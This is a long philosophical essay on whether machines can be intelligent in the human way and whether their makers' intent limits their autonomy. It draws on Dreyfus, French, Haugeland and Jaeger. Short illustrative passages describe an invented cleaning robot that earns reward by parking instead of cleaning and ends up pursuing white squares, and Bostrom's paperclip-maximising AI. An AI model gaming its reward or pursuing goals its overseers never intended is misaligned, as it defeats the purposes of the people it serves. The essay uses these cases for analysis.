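# Can a Machine Be Intelligent in the Human Way, and Does Its Makers' Intent Limit Its Autonomy?

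## What do the two claims say, and how are they connected?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the engineering of machines that do things people otherwise do by thinking, such as translating a letter or planning a route. People have had two doubts about AI since the field began, one about the kind of intelligence a machine can have and the other about whose purposes it serves when it acts. In popular argument, people tend to merge the two, reasoning that a machine has never lived, so there is nobody in it to want anything, and so its makers are really acting through it.

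The thought contains two claims. The first, the experience claim, is that no machine can be intelligent in the way humans are, because it has not lived. A post on the blog of Oxford University Press (2024) puts this very strongly, saying that "no machine is or ever will be 'intelligent.'" The post argues that before modernity, intelligence meant wisdom, not logic or calculation, and that this wisdom comes only from "the experiential knowledge of embodied spirits". On this view, faster chips and more data would not make a machine intelligent.

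The intent claim is that a machine's purposes are always its makers' purposes. Ada Lovelace made an early version of it in 1843, when she remarked that Charles Babbage's planned computing engine could do only what people knew how to order it to do. The computer scientist Joanna Bryson gives a plain modern version in *Robots Should Be Slaves* (2010): "We determine their goals and behaviour". She argues that this holds whether people set a robot's goals directly, specify its intelligence, or specify only how it acquires its intelligence, because people still made a deliberate decision to create robots at all. The same reasoning extends to a self-replicating machine, one that builds working copies of itself, including the instructions for building more. If a human decision started the line, the thousandth copy still carries human intent. The novelist Samuel Butler was already raising worries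 about machine reproduction in the 1860s.

Bryson is right about the origins of machines, but it is less clear what this proves about their goals. The decision to create something explains why it exists but doesn't by itself explain what it will do. Her chapter is also partly about what people *should* build and how to keep the blame for a robot's actions on the humans behind it.

Some critics hold both claims, or similar ones. Jobst Landgrebe, who founded an AI company, and the philosopher Barry Smith have written a book arguing that human-level AI is impossible. The University at Buffalo's notice about the book, *Routledge publishes book by Barry Smith and Jobst Landgrebe* (2022), reports that they also believe machines cannot have a will. They argue that every AI application rests on human intentions, even when the intention is to produce random outputs. They count the idea of machines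 that replicate themselves and break away from humanity among the field's unjustified projections.

### Thinking like a person and doing as well as one

A machine is *humanly intelligent* if it is intelligent in the way humans are, with human concepts, concerns and judgement. It has *human-level performance* at a task if it does the task as well as a competent person, by whatever means. A pocket calculator does long division better than any accountant, but nobody thinks it has human concerns.

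The Turing test measures performance. A judge exchanges typed messages with a hidden machine and a hidden person and tries to tell which is which. The philosopher Ned Block recounts in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* that early thinking about the test equated being intelligent with acting in a certain way, so the distinction between performance and experience hardly arose. Weiss (1990), in *On the Impossibility of Artificial Intelligence*, allows people to say that computers think, in the way they say that a watch tells the time, but this concession doesn't help an opponent of the experience claim.

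Landgrebe and Smith (2022), in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, show how easily the two notions run together. Their target is a machine that equals human intelligence or copes with the world's problems about as adequately as people do. The argument goes:

1. The only way to engineer such a machine is to emulate the human brain and nervous system in software.
2. Emulating a system requires a mathematical model that predicts its behaviour.
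3. Nobody can build such a model for a complex system, for reasons of mathematics and not of computing power.
4. The human brain and nervous system form a complex system, so the machine is impossible.

The first step ties performance to likeness. Landgrebe and Smith say they have considered and rejected the alternatives to emulation, but someone who thinks there are other routes to good performance can drop that step and still accept the experience claim. Landgrebe and Smith also deny that machines can match even a crow's general cognitive performance, and their second edition (Landgrebe and Smith, 2025) keeps the core argument. What machines turn out to be able to do therefore counts for or against their position, whereas no test score could count against the Oxford University Press post.

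"Living" is ambiguous too. It can mean having a human biography, such as a childhood, a mother tongue and people to lose, or it can mean being a biological organism. The Oxford University Press post uses both meanings, since it refers to experiential knowledge and also to human beings as living organisms with souls. But something can fit one meaning without the other. An oyster is alive but has no human biography, and a robot that spent twenty years in a family would have something like a biography but no metabolism. What could answer the experience claim depends on which meaning it relies on, because engineers might in principle give a machine an upbringing, but that would not make it an organism.

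### Where the makers' intent goes

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics* notes that AI covers many computational techniques. "Intent embedded in code" means different things for different techniques.

The phrase fits best where programmers write the rules line by line. If the program refuses withdrawals above a certain sum, a programmer wrote that limit into the code. Bolter (1984) describes how a programmer loads the code, starts it and leaves the machine to run for minutes or hours "in apparent independence", and for this kind of program the independence is only apparent. Even so, the code can differ from what the programmer intended, as it does when it contains a bug.

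A *trained system* is one whose behaviour comes from adjusting numerical weights using data or rewards, not from rules written line by line. Its programmers write a very large formula containing the weights, and a procedure for changing them. The procedure runs the formula on an example, measures the error in the output (or the reward that an action earned), and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that should reduce the error or raise the reward. After enough repetitions, the formula can translate text or steer a car. Nobody wrote the rule it follows, and the source code does not reveal it, because the behaviour depends on the weights. The programmers did choose the examples and the standard of success.

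An agent that uses tools runs a trained model in a loop. The model produces a command, such as to search the web or run code. An ordinary program executes the command and returns the result, and the model produces the next command, until it signals that it has finished. Much of the intent now arrives in plain language after training, as standing instructions from the company that deploys the agent and as requests from the user. A web page that the agent opens may also contain instructions from a stranger.

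So when someone says that a machine carries human intent, they may be referring to any of four things:

- *makers' intent*: what the people who design, train and deploy the system want it to do (and they may not all want the same);
- the *stated objective*: what the code or the training objective literally specifies;
- the *disposition*: what the finished system tends to do, including in situations nobody foresaw;
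- the *use*: what the people who have the system use it for.

Suppose a firm wants a robot that keeps floors clean. It trains the robot with a reward of one point for every minute in which a sensor detects no dust on the floor around the robot. In an hour, a robot that sweeps for twenty minutes and then moves around on the clean floor earns forty points. A robot that goes straight to a clean spot and stays there earns nearly sixty. The stated objective therefore gives a higher score for parking than for cleaning, even though the makers want clean floors.

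Now suppose that the training rooms are dusty except for the charging mat, a white square that the staff wipe every morning. Training strengthens whatever movements led to points, so the finished robot heads for white squares. In a customer's house, the only white square is a dusty bath mat. The robot drives onto it and stays there, with its sensor registering dust all day. Its disposition matches neither the makers' intent nor the stated objective, since it would earn no points on the bath mat if it were still being scored.

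Bryson would say that the firm is responsible for this robot, and that seems right. But being responsible for an outcome is different from intending it, and the strong form of the intent claim is about what machines are doing, not who is legally liable.

The owner's doorstop raises a further difficulty. A thing's *function* is what it is for, whether by design or by a history of selection. In their encyclopedia entry *Intentionality*, the philosophers of mind Dennett and Haugeland (1987) describe a soft-drink machine built to accept American quarters and then shipped to Panama, where the quarter-balboa coin is struck from the same stock and triggers the same mechanism. Nothing inside the machine has changed. Yet if the local franchise holder chose it for its ability to detect quarter-balboas, that is now its function, and accepting an American quarter counts as a mistake. If the machine arrived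 in Panama by accident, its first acceptance of a quarter-balboa means nothing until somebody puts the machine to use.

If we accept this account of function, the vending machine refutes the intent claim as Bryson's successors might summarize it, that a machine's purposes are always its makers' purposes, but not the broader claim that they are always *some* human's purposes. Defenders of the intent claim need to specify which version they mean.

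### Aboutness and autonomy

The vending machine example belongs to an older debate about *intentionality*, the philosophical term for being about or directed at something. A belief about icebergs has intentionality, unlike an iceberg itself. The term can be misleading because intentionality is not the same as intending to act. A memory of Paris is about Paris but involves no plan to go there.

A thing has *derived intentionality* if it is about something only because someone gave it a meaning or a use, as with a road sign. It has *original intentionality* if it is about something without depending on anyone else's mind for this. 1000-Word Philosophy (2014), an online introduction to the subject, credits the distinction to John Searle, a philosopher well known for denying that running a program amounts to understanding. On this view, a chess computer has states that are about the board and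 a goal of beating its opponent, but both derive from us. Dennett and Haugeland grant that this view has persuaded many people that no artefact could ever think on its own account, but add that it "is not really an argument".

Dennett goes further and denies that anything has original intentionality. He argues that a shopping list held in memory has only derived meaning, just like one on paper. Adams and Aizawa, in *Defending Non-Derived Content* (2006), reply that he fails to establish this for thoughts, which give street signs and other such things their content. The dispute still matters because, if Dennett is right, people's intentionality is also derived, so having only derived intentionality cannot by itself show that machines have no purposes of their own.

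Autonomy has a weaker and a stronger sense. *Operational autonomy* is the capacity to pursue a given goal without human guidance. A self-driving car has it when it picks its own way through traffic to an address a passenger typed in. *Full autonomy* is the capacity to decide what one's own goals or principles will be or, in Kant's phrase, to "give oneself the law". The term comes from *Fully Autonomous AI* (2020), in which the philosopher Wolfhart Totschnig argues, against most writers on the long-term risks of AI, that a machine could come to change its *final goal*, the goal it pursues for its own sake and not as a means to another.

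There are many possibilities between serving the makers and being fully autonomous. The robot on the bath mat, for example, is doing something its makers didn't intend, but nobody would say it chose anything.

### Does the intent claim follow from the experience claim?

The claim that no machine is humanly intelligent does not by itself imply that no machine has purposes of its own. That inference needs the extra premise that only humanly intelligent things have purposes of their own, and animals are evidence against that premise. A crow that hides food has a goal that nobody assigned it, though it does not think with human concepts. A machine could likewise fail to be humanly intelligent and still have goals that no human gave it.

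Lacking human judgement may even make a machine worse at carrying out its makers' intent. Totschnig retells the philosopher Nick Bostrom's story of an AI whose makers give it the final goal of producing paper clips, and which becomes powerful enough to turn the whole universe into them. The makers wanted nothing like this result, but the machine lacked the ordinary human sense of when there are enough paper clips.

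The opposite combination looks possible too. A civil servant brings a full human understanding to a policy she had no part in choosing, and engineers might build a machine with human concepts and a settled wish to do other people's laundry. One challenge to this is the thought that truly human-equivalent AI would have full autonomy. Segerdahl (2022) describes this thought in a research ethics blog post on Totschnig's article, and wonders whether people who reason this way are projecting a flattering self-image onto machines. A machine able to set its own ends might still serve ours, as the civil servant does, but it could also stop, so the intent claim would be false of it. Therefore, if human-equivalent AI must have this ability and the intent claim holds for every possible machine, no machine is humanly intelligent. This reasoning infers part of the experience claim from the intent claim,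 while people usually argue in the other direction.

The usual inference has one more plausible version, which uses "living" in its second sense, being alive. A crow is living in this sense even though it has no human biography. If only organisms can have anything at stake, and only things with something at stake can have purposes of their own, then a machine that is not an organism has no purposes of its own. This argument would not depend on human experience, and it would group the oyster with humans rather than with machines.

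## Does intelligence of the human kind require having lived a human life?

People get their concepts, concerns and judgement in the course of a life. A child learns what "hot" means partly from a stove, and what a promise is partly from somebody who breaks one. The argument from biography builds on this:

1. People acquire human concepts, concerns and judgement by living a human life.
2. Nothing can acquire them in any other way.
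3. No machine lives a human life, and none ever will.
4. So no machine is humanly intelligent, and none ever will be.

The first premise is largely true, but it does not establish the second. People once became immune to measles only by catching it, and now most of them get their immunity from a vaccine. Defenders of the argument have to explain what a life supplies that nothing else can. Some hold that living is the only practical way to acquire certain information and skills, a claim that experiments could refute. Others hold that having a life is part of what understanding *is*, so a machine without one would understand nothing even if it had all the information. It is hard to see what experiment could refute this second claim.

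The third premise is also hard to defend without weakening the second. Engineers might one day give a machine an upbringing, so the third premise is safe only if "a human life" includes being born to a mother, growing old and dying. But it is less obvious that anyone needs all of that to understand irony.

### Food, sex and sport

In his 1948 report *Intelligent Machinery*, the mathematician Alan Turing, who proposed the Turing test two years later, considered which parts of human life a thinking machine would miss. He wrote that one way to build such a machine would be to take a man and replace every part of him with machinery, including cameras, microphones, wheels and an electronic brain. The machine would have to roam the countryside to find things out for itself, and even then it would have no contact with food, sex, sport and many other things that interest people. Turing thought this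 method was probably the sure way to make a thinking machine but much too slow. He proposed starting with a brain that had little or no body and giving it work that needs little contact with the world, such as chess.

Turing was more doubtful about languages. He thought learning them would be the most impressive of the tasks he considered, because it is the most human, but he suspected it depended too much on sense organs and movement. As a guess about performance, this was wrong. *Language models*, trained systems that produce text by repeatedly predicting what comes next, write fluently without having a body.

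Turing's roaming machine lacks appetite. A machine that never gets hungry has no reason of its own to want food, so it does seem to lack some human concerns. It is less clear that it would lack human concepts. Many people have no interest in sport and some never have sex, but we don't usually think they are unable to understand novels about either. Helen Keller lost her sight and hearing at nineteen months and went on to take a university degree and write books that sighted, hearing readers understand. Her case shows that people can have human concepts without sight or hearing, but she still had touch, taste, smell, hunger and a family, so it doesn't show that people could have those concepts without any senses.

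A defender of the argument can reply that no single item on the list is essential, but everyone has most of them. That seems fair. It also makes living a human life a matter of degree, so a robot with cameras, touch sensors and a household to live in might partly live one.

### Skills and the body

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus gave the body a bigger role. He criticized the early AI research that treated common sense as a huge store of facts plus rules for applying them. In *What Computers Still Can't Do* (1992), he recounts how this research ran into trouble over children's stories, because nobody knew how to give a program the background that a four-year-old brings to even the simplest story. He argued that most of this background is *know-how*, or skill in dealing with things and people. Programmers who tried to convey it to a computer as facts would also have to spell out people's interests,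 feelings and bodily capacities, which he thought was hopeless.

His brother Stuart supplied an argument that skill doesn't consist of rules. A beginner at chess follows rules about features that anyone can pick out, such as the balance of pieces. With experience, the player notices things that depend on the whole position, like a weakness on the king's side, and then learns to look at the board with a goal in mind. Later still, the player sees at once which way the game is heading, and a grandmaster usually just sees the move. The brothers saw no reason to think that an expert still follows the beginner's rules unconsciously, any more than a cyclist who learned with training wheels is now using invisible ones.

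This is a good objection to writing common sense down as rules, but it doesn't apply to all machines, and Dreyfus didn't claim it did. He says nobody has proved this sort of AI impossible, and by 1992 he regarded his book as a view of "a bygone period of history". He also saw a great advantage in neural networks, trained systems loosely inspired by brain cells, because they learn a skill from examples without anyone stating the rules.

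One of Dreyfus's examples is NETtalk, a network that learned to read printed English aloud. It started with random connection strengths and produced noise, but after many hours of training, its speech was easy for a native speaker to follow. Researchers trained it from several different starting points and found no consistent set of higher-level features across the resulting versions. Dreyfus took this as evidence that coping with a task doesn't require a theory of it, which he also believed about people. But NETtalk had no childhood and essentially no body. If it had even a little know-how, then know-how in itself does not require a human life.

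Dreyfus had another argument that does apply to trained systems. A network has to generalise from its examples to new cases, and any set of examples fits many different generalisations. He told a story, without giving a source, about an army network that learned to pick out photographs of forests with tanks in them. It failed on new photographs, and someone later noticed that the original tank photographs were taken on a sunny day and the others on a cloudy one. The network had apparently learned to detect shadows. Dreyfus thought that a network must share our common-sense understanding of the world to generalise as we do, and that our bodies shape this understanding. Our bodies lead us, for example, to see symmetric objects as similar. We would call a system stupid if it treated mirror images as different kinds of thing but grouped together everything with a bit of red on it.

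An engineer can fix the mirror-image problem by training the network on a reflected copy of every picture. Dreyfus objected that in such fixes the designer supplies the human generalisation, and the network still lacks the common sense to adapt to other contexts. He suggested that a network might need the size, architecture and initial wiring of a human brain to generalise as people do. He wrote that the neural-network approach was "merely getting its deserved chance to fail".

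It has done much better than he expected. Take the sentence "I left my raincoat in the bathtub, because it was still wet." Grammar doesn't settle whether "it" is the coat or the tub, and readers work it out from what they know about wet coats. Lemelin (2025) reports in *Haugeland's understanding* that ChatGPT picks the coat and can explain why the other reading makes little sense. Researchers who had promoted a well-known test made up of such sentences now concede that language models have overcome it. So networks without human bodies have learned a good deal about how people generalise, although they learned it from text written by people with bodies.

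The remaining part of the argument concerns relevance. Dreyfus, following the philosopher Martin Heidegger, held that a carpenter at work experiences a hammer as something to drive nails with, and notices its weight only when it is too heavy. At MIT, Philip Agre and David Chapman tried to build this idea into programs that played computer games. The programs represented things by their role in what the player was doing, as in "the cup I am drinking from". Dreyfus admired the attempt but complained that the programmers had decided in advance which features could be relevant.

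The computer scientist Seymour Papert had little patience with this style of criticism. In *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (hosted on the website Daily Papert), he points out that whether a mechanical arm can move fast and precisely enough to intercept a ball is a routine technical problem on which Heidegger's reflections have no bearing. Papert is right about the arm, but the question about relevance is whether the robot would treat the ball as something to catch without a programmer having decided that it should. Training now gives engineers a way to work on that too.

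### Would you call a teddy bear Flugly?

The psychologist Robert French made the argument from biography testable. In *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test* (1990), he accepts that any machine that passed the Turing test would be intelligent, but argues that none could pass unless it had experienced the world as people have. The judge can detect a machine without that experience by asking what French calls *subcognitive* questions, whose answers depend on associations that people form without noticing.

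One set of questions uses "Flugly", a made-up name that can't be looked up. The judge asks how plausible it is, from 0 to 10, as a child's name for a favourite teddy bear, as the surname of a bank accountant in a W. C. Fields film, and as the surname of a glamorous film star. French thinks that people picturing a teddy bear half-hear "snugly" and "cuddly", and also "ugly", which reminds them of the Ugly Duckling and makes the name sweeter. The same sounds make it a terrible name for a film star.

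Before the test, the judge asks a group of people fifty to a hundred of these questions and averages their marks. She then asks the two hidden candidates the same questions and picks as the human the one whose marks are closer to the averages. In an invented example, the group gives Flugly 8 for the bear, 7 for the accountant and 1 for the film star. The human candidate answers 7, 8 and 2, which is off by one each time, or 3 in total. A machine with no feeling for the word answers 5 every time to limit its error, and is off by 3, 2 and 4, or 9 in total. A single question could mislead the judge, but a hundred are unlikely to.

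French doesn't think banning such questions would help the machine, because ordinary questions draw on the same associations. "Rate dry leaves as hiding places" contains only everyday words, but no definition of dry leaves mentions that children like to hide in piles of them.

On this account, having lived a human life matters because of the associations it produces. French allows that programmers might in theory set all of these by hand, but finds it very implausible that they could in practice. His second premise is therefore a judgment about what is practical, and he doesn't consider whether a machine could extract the associations from what people have written.

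Peter Turney, an AI researcher at the National Research Council of Canada, tried this with a search engine that indexed about 350 million English web pages. Turney (2001), in *Answering Subcognitive Turing Test Questions*, treats Flugly as similar to any capitalised word beginning with "Flu". For the teddy bear, he counted the pages that contained both "bear" and "teddy", and then worked out the share of them in which a "Flu" word appeared within ten words of "bear":

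share for the bear = 421 / 508,833 ≈ 0.00083

He did the same for "accountant" with "movie", and for "actress" with "glamorous". He then rescaled the results linearly so that the lowest share scored 1 and the highest scored 10.

| Role | Pages with a "Flu" word nearby | All pages for the role | Share | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glamorous actress | 1 | 12,216 | 0.00008 | 1 |
| Film accountant | 4 | 21,682 | 0.00018 | 2 |
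| Teddy bear | 421 | 508,833 | 0.00083 | 10 |

This is the order French said most people would give, though he would probably have rated the accountant higher. The method also ranked coconut shells above radios, and radios above banana peels, as musical instruments, which seems right.

The details are less impressive. The one page found for the actress was about an advertising campaign by the National Fluid Milk Processors Promotion Board, and the word near "actress" was "Fluid". When Turney asked about smells, a hospital corridor and a wet bath towel each scored a neutral 5 only because the search found no page that called either one nice or bad. His only check against human opinion was an informal survey, and he admits that his own unconscious associations may have influenced his choice of search terms.

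Still, he tried each question only once, and his method does little more than count words. If it recovers even some of the knowledge French thought people could gain only by living a human life, the second premise looks doubtful for this kind of knowledge. Later experiments on what language models capture about sensory experience have tested the same idea with far better tools.

French's test may also be too strict to tell us who is humanly intelligent, since a candidate may fail simply because it has had a different life from the judge's. He imagines a being just like us except that its eyes are on its knees. It would experience cycling, long trousers and crowded hallways differently, and a judge could detect it by its different associations. But it could still have friends, debts and a sense of humour, and it would be odd to deny that it had human concepts. A herder in Mongolia who has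 never heard of W. C. Fields would do badly on the Flugly questions too. French avoids that problem by assuming that the judge, the human candidate and the people she polls all come from one culture, and that the machine is trying to pass as a member of it. In *Peeking Behind the Screen* (2000), he concludes that a machine could pass only if it were a "physical, social and behavioural carbon copy of ourselves".

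### Seagulls and aeroplanes

French says his argument is about human intelligence, not intelligence in general, and explains the difference with a parable. On a Nordic island where seagulls are the only flying animals, two philosophers try to define flight and give up. They agree to certify that a thing can fly only if they cannot tell it apart from a seagull on a radar screen. Helicopters, jets, bats and hummingbirds all fail. Their test is for flying the way Nordic seagulls do, and French thinks the Turing test is similarly a test for being intelligent the way humans are. He believes that any intelligence needs some underlying network of associations, but not necessarily a human one.

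The linguist Daniel Everett also compares intelligence to flight, but draws the harsher conclusion that artificial intelligence is not real intelligence. In *A Cultural Context*, he argues that human thinking emerges from the interaction of the body, the emotions, culture and the brain, a view close to that of the Vatican's 2025 note on AI. He says that computers cannot love or urinate, and that "there is no computer with cousins and opinions about them." He thinks comparing a computer's reasoning with a person's is like comparing an Airbus with an eagle, because both obey the same physics and stay up for a while but have nothing else in common.

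His comparison doesn't support that last step. An Airbus does fly, and it carries far more than an eagle can. If machine intelligence is to ours as the Airbus is to the eagle, it is real intelligence of a different kind, which is French's conclusion. The argument from biography therefore doesn't rule out human-level performance, and it doesn't support the Oxford University Press post's stronger claim that no machine will ever be intelligent at all.

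Parts of Everett's statement are also out of date. He wrote that no computer can learn a human language, and that until AI recreates bodies, emotions and social roles, it will be useful for things like vacuum cleaners, calculators and cute little robots. AI has become useful for much more without recreating bodies, emotions or social roles.

### Could a machine have an upbringing?

The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated a conversation with a psychologist, thought the difference in kind mattered a great deal. In a passage from his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason*, quoted in Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Joseph Weizenbaum*, he grants that computers may attain any amount of intelligence but insists that it will always be "alien to genuine human problems and concerns". He adds that no other organism can face human problems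 in human terms either. His criterion is therefore being human, not just being alive, and it excludes dolphins as well as computers.

Weizenbaum thought much of the difference between people and computers lay in how people become members of a society. According to the preface of *Human-like Computers*, he conceded under pressure that computers could be "socialized" in an extremely limited sense, and then asked how a human's socialization must differ from a machine's. He said the answer was so obvious that the question was ludicrous, if not obscene, and he didn't give it. Presumably he meant, roughly, that a baby will die unless people look after it, and that it learns to talk and behave from those same people, whose love it wants.

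*The Limits of Computation*, an essay that looks back at ELIZA to understand ChatGPT, stresses Weizenbaum's view that human thought does not reduce to logical functions. But Weizenbaum was also making a moral point about what people should hand over to computers. Someone could agree, for example, that a machine should not sentence prisoners without taking a position on what a machine brought up among people would be like.

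Neither French nor Everett holds that the third premise will always be true. Everett says AI may one day recreate bodies, emotions and social roles. French believes people could in theory build a machine that falls off bicycles, smells sewage and tastes strawberries, although he assumed no computer would do these things in the foreseeable future.

Having even a very full record of an upbringing is not the same as having been brought up. A later essay by French, *Moving Beyond the Turing Test*, mentions a recording of the sights and sounds of 85% of an infant's waking life from birth to the age of three. A machine trained on the recording could learn what happens when a child reaches for a full cup, but it would not have reached for anything itself or been scolded for a spill. A robot living with a family could reach for things and be corrected, and its later behaviour could depend on what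 had happened, which would be an upbringing in at least a thin sense.

Living in a household isn't enough, though. A family cat grows up with the children and has a body, regular meals and affection, but it never learns what a promise is because it doesn't have a human brain. Everett's account includes the brain's specialised capacities and a human evolutionary history, which people inherit rather than acquire by living.

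This is a problem for both sides. An engineer can't make a robot intelligent in the human way just by raising it like a child. But the first premise is also incomplete, because people inherit part of what makes them intelligent in the human way. If a baby can get that part from its genes, it's not clear why a machine couldn't get an equivalent from its designers.

### Having something to lose

John Haugeland thought that machines lack concern for how things turn out. In his 1979 essay *Understanding Natural Language*, he wrote that "the trouble with artificial intelligence is that computers don't give a damn". Lemelin explains that Haugeland reached this conclusion by asking how much a reader has to bring to a text to understand it.

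Understanding can depend on a fixed system of rules. A chess move, for example, makes sense only given the rules and the moves before it. Readers also need common sense, as in the raincoat example, and a grasp of the whole situation. Lancaster University's *The Prospects for AI*, a set of lecture notes, illustrates this last requirement with a story about a man called Khoja, who is startled to see the moon in a well and fetches a rope and hook to pull it out. The hook catches on a rock, and when he heaves, it breaks loose and he falls on his back. He then sees the moon in the sky and is proud of the good job he has done. To get the joke, a reader has to realize that Khoja saw a reflection in the well, which the story never mentions.

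Haugeland's final requirement is that the reader must care about who they are over time. He thought that only a being that does so can care about guilt or folly, self-respect or achievement, life or death, and that only such a being can read. Readers who have made fools of themselves know how Khoja looks to other people. Lancaster University similarly says that computers have no sense of a self that experience could diminish or enlarge.

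Lemelin thinks that today's language models appear to meet all of Haugeland's conditions except this one. He also warns against treating care as something engineers could add to a system that otherwise understands. He gives the example of a biologist studying cell division. She has to attend closely to what she observes and to the standards of her field, and getting it right matters to her goals, her self-esteem and her life with other people. In his view, nobody could understand anything as a cell without caring in this way, and a language model that doesn't care isn't reading at all.

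If that is right, the second premise is true whatever machines can do. The drawback is that nothing a machine writes could count as evidence against it. Lemelin accepts that machines now seem functionally equivalent to people in many respects at handling language, and he notes that some researchers doubt there is any meaningful difference between real and fake understanding. It is also hard to believe that a person needs a sense of self to understand that the bus leaves at nine. Haugeland could reply that a timetable means something only to people who have somewhere to be. That seems to explain why people make timetables, but it is not obvious that understanding one requires having somewhere to be.

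Whether a machine could care is a separate question, and Haugeland did not rule it out, writing that machines "at present" lack any personality. Rewards in training don't seem to be enough to make a machine care, because once the floor-cleaning robot is in a customer's house, nothing happens to it if the floor stays dirty. A better candidate for caring would be a machine that remembered its past, worked for years on the same projects and could lose the trust of people it depended on.

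Mortality is also relevant because Lemelin reads Haugeland's essay alongside his later work on Heidegger's account of death and finitude. A machine's owners could easily make its loss permanent by keeping no backup, but it is much harder to see how to make that loss matter to the machine. Small children follow stories and love their parents well before they grasp that they will die, so knowing about death can't be necessary for all human understanding.

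If only organisms can have anything at stake, because they have to keep themselves alive through metabolism, then the main obstacle to a machine's caring about anything is its lack of a metabolism rather than its lack of a childhood.

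## Does it require being biologically alive?

Crows, oysters and bacteria don't live human lives, but they can all die, and they all do things that keep them alive. Some biologists and philosophers think purposes begin with this need to stay alive.

### How a cell makes itself

The Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela introduced the term *autopoiesis*, from the Greek words for "self" and "making". It means the continuous self-production by which a living thing makes and maintains its own parts and boundary. Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, illustrates it with a free-living cell, which keeps itself going in a circle:

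1. The cell takes in nutrients and turns them into large molecules, including proteins and the fatty molecules called lipids.
2. A new protein is a long chain that does nothing useful until it folds into shape. The cell's DNA fixes the order of the links, but the folding also depends on the fluid inside the cell having the right composition.
3. The cell keeps the fluid right by moving nutrients and salts in, and waste out, through its outer membrane.
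4. The membrane consists largely of lipids, and the gates and pumps in it are folded proteins, so the cell can control this traffic only with things it has already made.

If one part of the circle stops for long, the others stop too and the cell falls apart. A car factory is different because it makes cars, while other firms build and repair the factory. A candle flame comes closer, since it melts the wax that feeds it, but it doesn't make the wax or the wick.

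Rennard (2004), in *Perspectives for Strong Artificial Life*, objects that autopoiesis doesn't distinguish living things from nonliving ones, since Bénard cells, the regular currents that form in a heated layer of liquid, are autopoietic but clearly not alive. However, the currents don't seem to be autopoietic, because they don't produce the liquid they consist of.

### From staying alive to being intelligent

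Jaeger, a philosopher of biology in Vienna, uses autopoiesis to argue that today's kind of AI will not become generally intelligent. A cell has to keep working to exist, so it has a goal that nobody gave it, which is to stay alive. Food and poison matter to it for that reason. A computer program doesn't have to do anything to exist. Someone can store it, erase it and reload it years later, and it will run as well as before. Jaeger infers that a program's goals always come from the people who write, train or use it. He therefore thinks it lacks *agency*, by which he means the ability to define and pursue one's own goals, and that general intelligence requires agency.

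Part of this comes from the philosopher Hans Jonas, whose book *The Phenomenon of Life* appeared in 1966. Jaeger reports that Jonas called the cell's constant need to do physical work its "thermodynamic predicament". This need makes the cell's life precarious, but the work also gives the cell some power to determine what it does, which Jonas called "needful freedom".

Bruiger (2021) holds in *What Is Intelligence in the Context of AGI?* that if an AI is not an artificial organism, the intelligence it shows belongs to its creators. This would supply the missing connection between the experience claim and the intent claim.

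The bath-mat robot tends to head for white squares, and a bacterium tends to swim towards sugar. In the preprint *From Maps to Metabolism*, Bishop and Nasuto (2026) adopt the psychologist Mark Bickhard's account of why serving its own survival would make the bacterium's tendency a goal. On his account, an organism gets something right if acting on it helps to keep the organism going, and wrong if it doesn't. A bacterium that swims into poison has therefore made a mistake whether or not anyone is watching. The robot, like the soft-drink machine in Panama, makes a mistake only relative to what people want from it.

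This is a real difference between bacteria and today's robots, but survival is a poor standard for judging most human thought. A hiker who wrongly believes that a bear is behind her may run and so escape a landslide, but her belief is still false. An astronomer's correct belief about a distant galaxy does not help her survive. Bickhard's account may explain how it first became possible to be right or wrong, but people now have ideas of truth and error that go far beyond staying alive.

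### Bees, hunger strikers and frozen spores

A worker honeybee that stings a bear usually dies. Jaeger admits that organisms sometimes sacrifice themselves and says that most of these sacrifices make sense because they benefit offspring or other relatives. But then natural selection, rather than the bee's own self-maintenance, explains its goal of defending the hive. Nobody told the bee to defend the hive, but it didn't choose to do so either. Likewise, a bacterium can tell nutrients from toxins because its ancestors evolved the mechanisms for doing so.

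Jaeger's claim that organisms "set" their own goals conflates having a goal that no person assigned with deciding what one's goals will be. Bacteria do the first at most. Deciding one's own goals is what Totschnig calls full autonomy, and self-production alone doesn't provide it.

People can also pursue goals that work against their survival. A hunger striker starves for a political cause, and far more people spend years learning the violin or collecting stamps, which does nothing to keep them alive. Jaeger treats suicide as a curious exception that takes considerable effort. A defender could plausibly add that human goals grew out of bodily needs over a very long time. But since a goal can work against a metabolism, it's less obvious that having a goal requires one.

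The claim about storing and reloading is slightly less decisive than it looks. *Is Metabolism Necessary?* (Boden, 1998) discusses seeds and spores that spend centuries frozen or entombed. Some of their chemistry may have continued very slowly, but even if it had stopped completely, we would still call such a spore dormant, not dead. So surviving a long pause does not show that a thing has no needs. Jaeger can reply that a thawed spore must resume metabolizing or die, whereas a reloaded program can sit idle forever, and this seems to be the difference that matters.

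It is harder to conclude from this that all of a program's goals come from outside. Jaeger writes that language models are "by definition" programmed to do a specific task, even one as general as finding patterns to complete phrases. But that task is only the stated objective of their training, and the bath-mat robot's disposition didn't match its stated objective. Jaeger could say that the robot has a habit, not a goal. That may be right, but then its behaviour doesn't serve anyone's goal, including its makers'.

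### Intelligence without goals of one's own

Jaeger thinks general intelligence includes, at a minimum, reasoning, solving problems, learning, using common sense, setting and adjusting one's own goals, coping with ambiguous or ill-defined situations, and finding new ways to represent what one knows. Because this list includes setting goals, nothing without agency is generally intelligent by definition. Someone who leaves that item off the list can agree with everything Jaeger says about cells and still expect a lifeless machine to reach human-level performance on every task people give it.

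Hossaini (2025), in *Modelling the Threat from AI*, starts from much the same biology and distinguishes agency from intelligence. Bacteria look after their own interests with hardly any intelligence, and agency evolved long before clever animals did. Hossaini also says that intelligence of any degree doesn't by itself motivate behaviour, so a system could be very good at answering questions without wanting anything.

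Jaeger also makes predictions that don't depend on his definition. He thinks only reasoning, problem solving and some learning can be formalized, and that current AI can't deal with the rest. He says an algorithm operates in a "small world", where every problem is already well defined, while an organism lives in a "large world", where information is scarce and often misleading and the organism must first work out what its problem is.

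Jaeger's predictions about common sense and ambiguity have not held up well. Language models can work out what "it" refers to in the sentence about the raincoat and the bathtub, which requires using common sense to resolve an ambiguity. He also expected algorithms to affect the world only through people, but agents that use tools already run commands and open web pages without a person relaying each step. He could call all this mimicry, as his title does, but that label would not help us predict what a machine will fail to do if its imitation is good enough to resolve ambiguous sentences.

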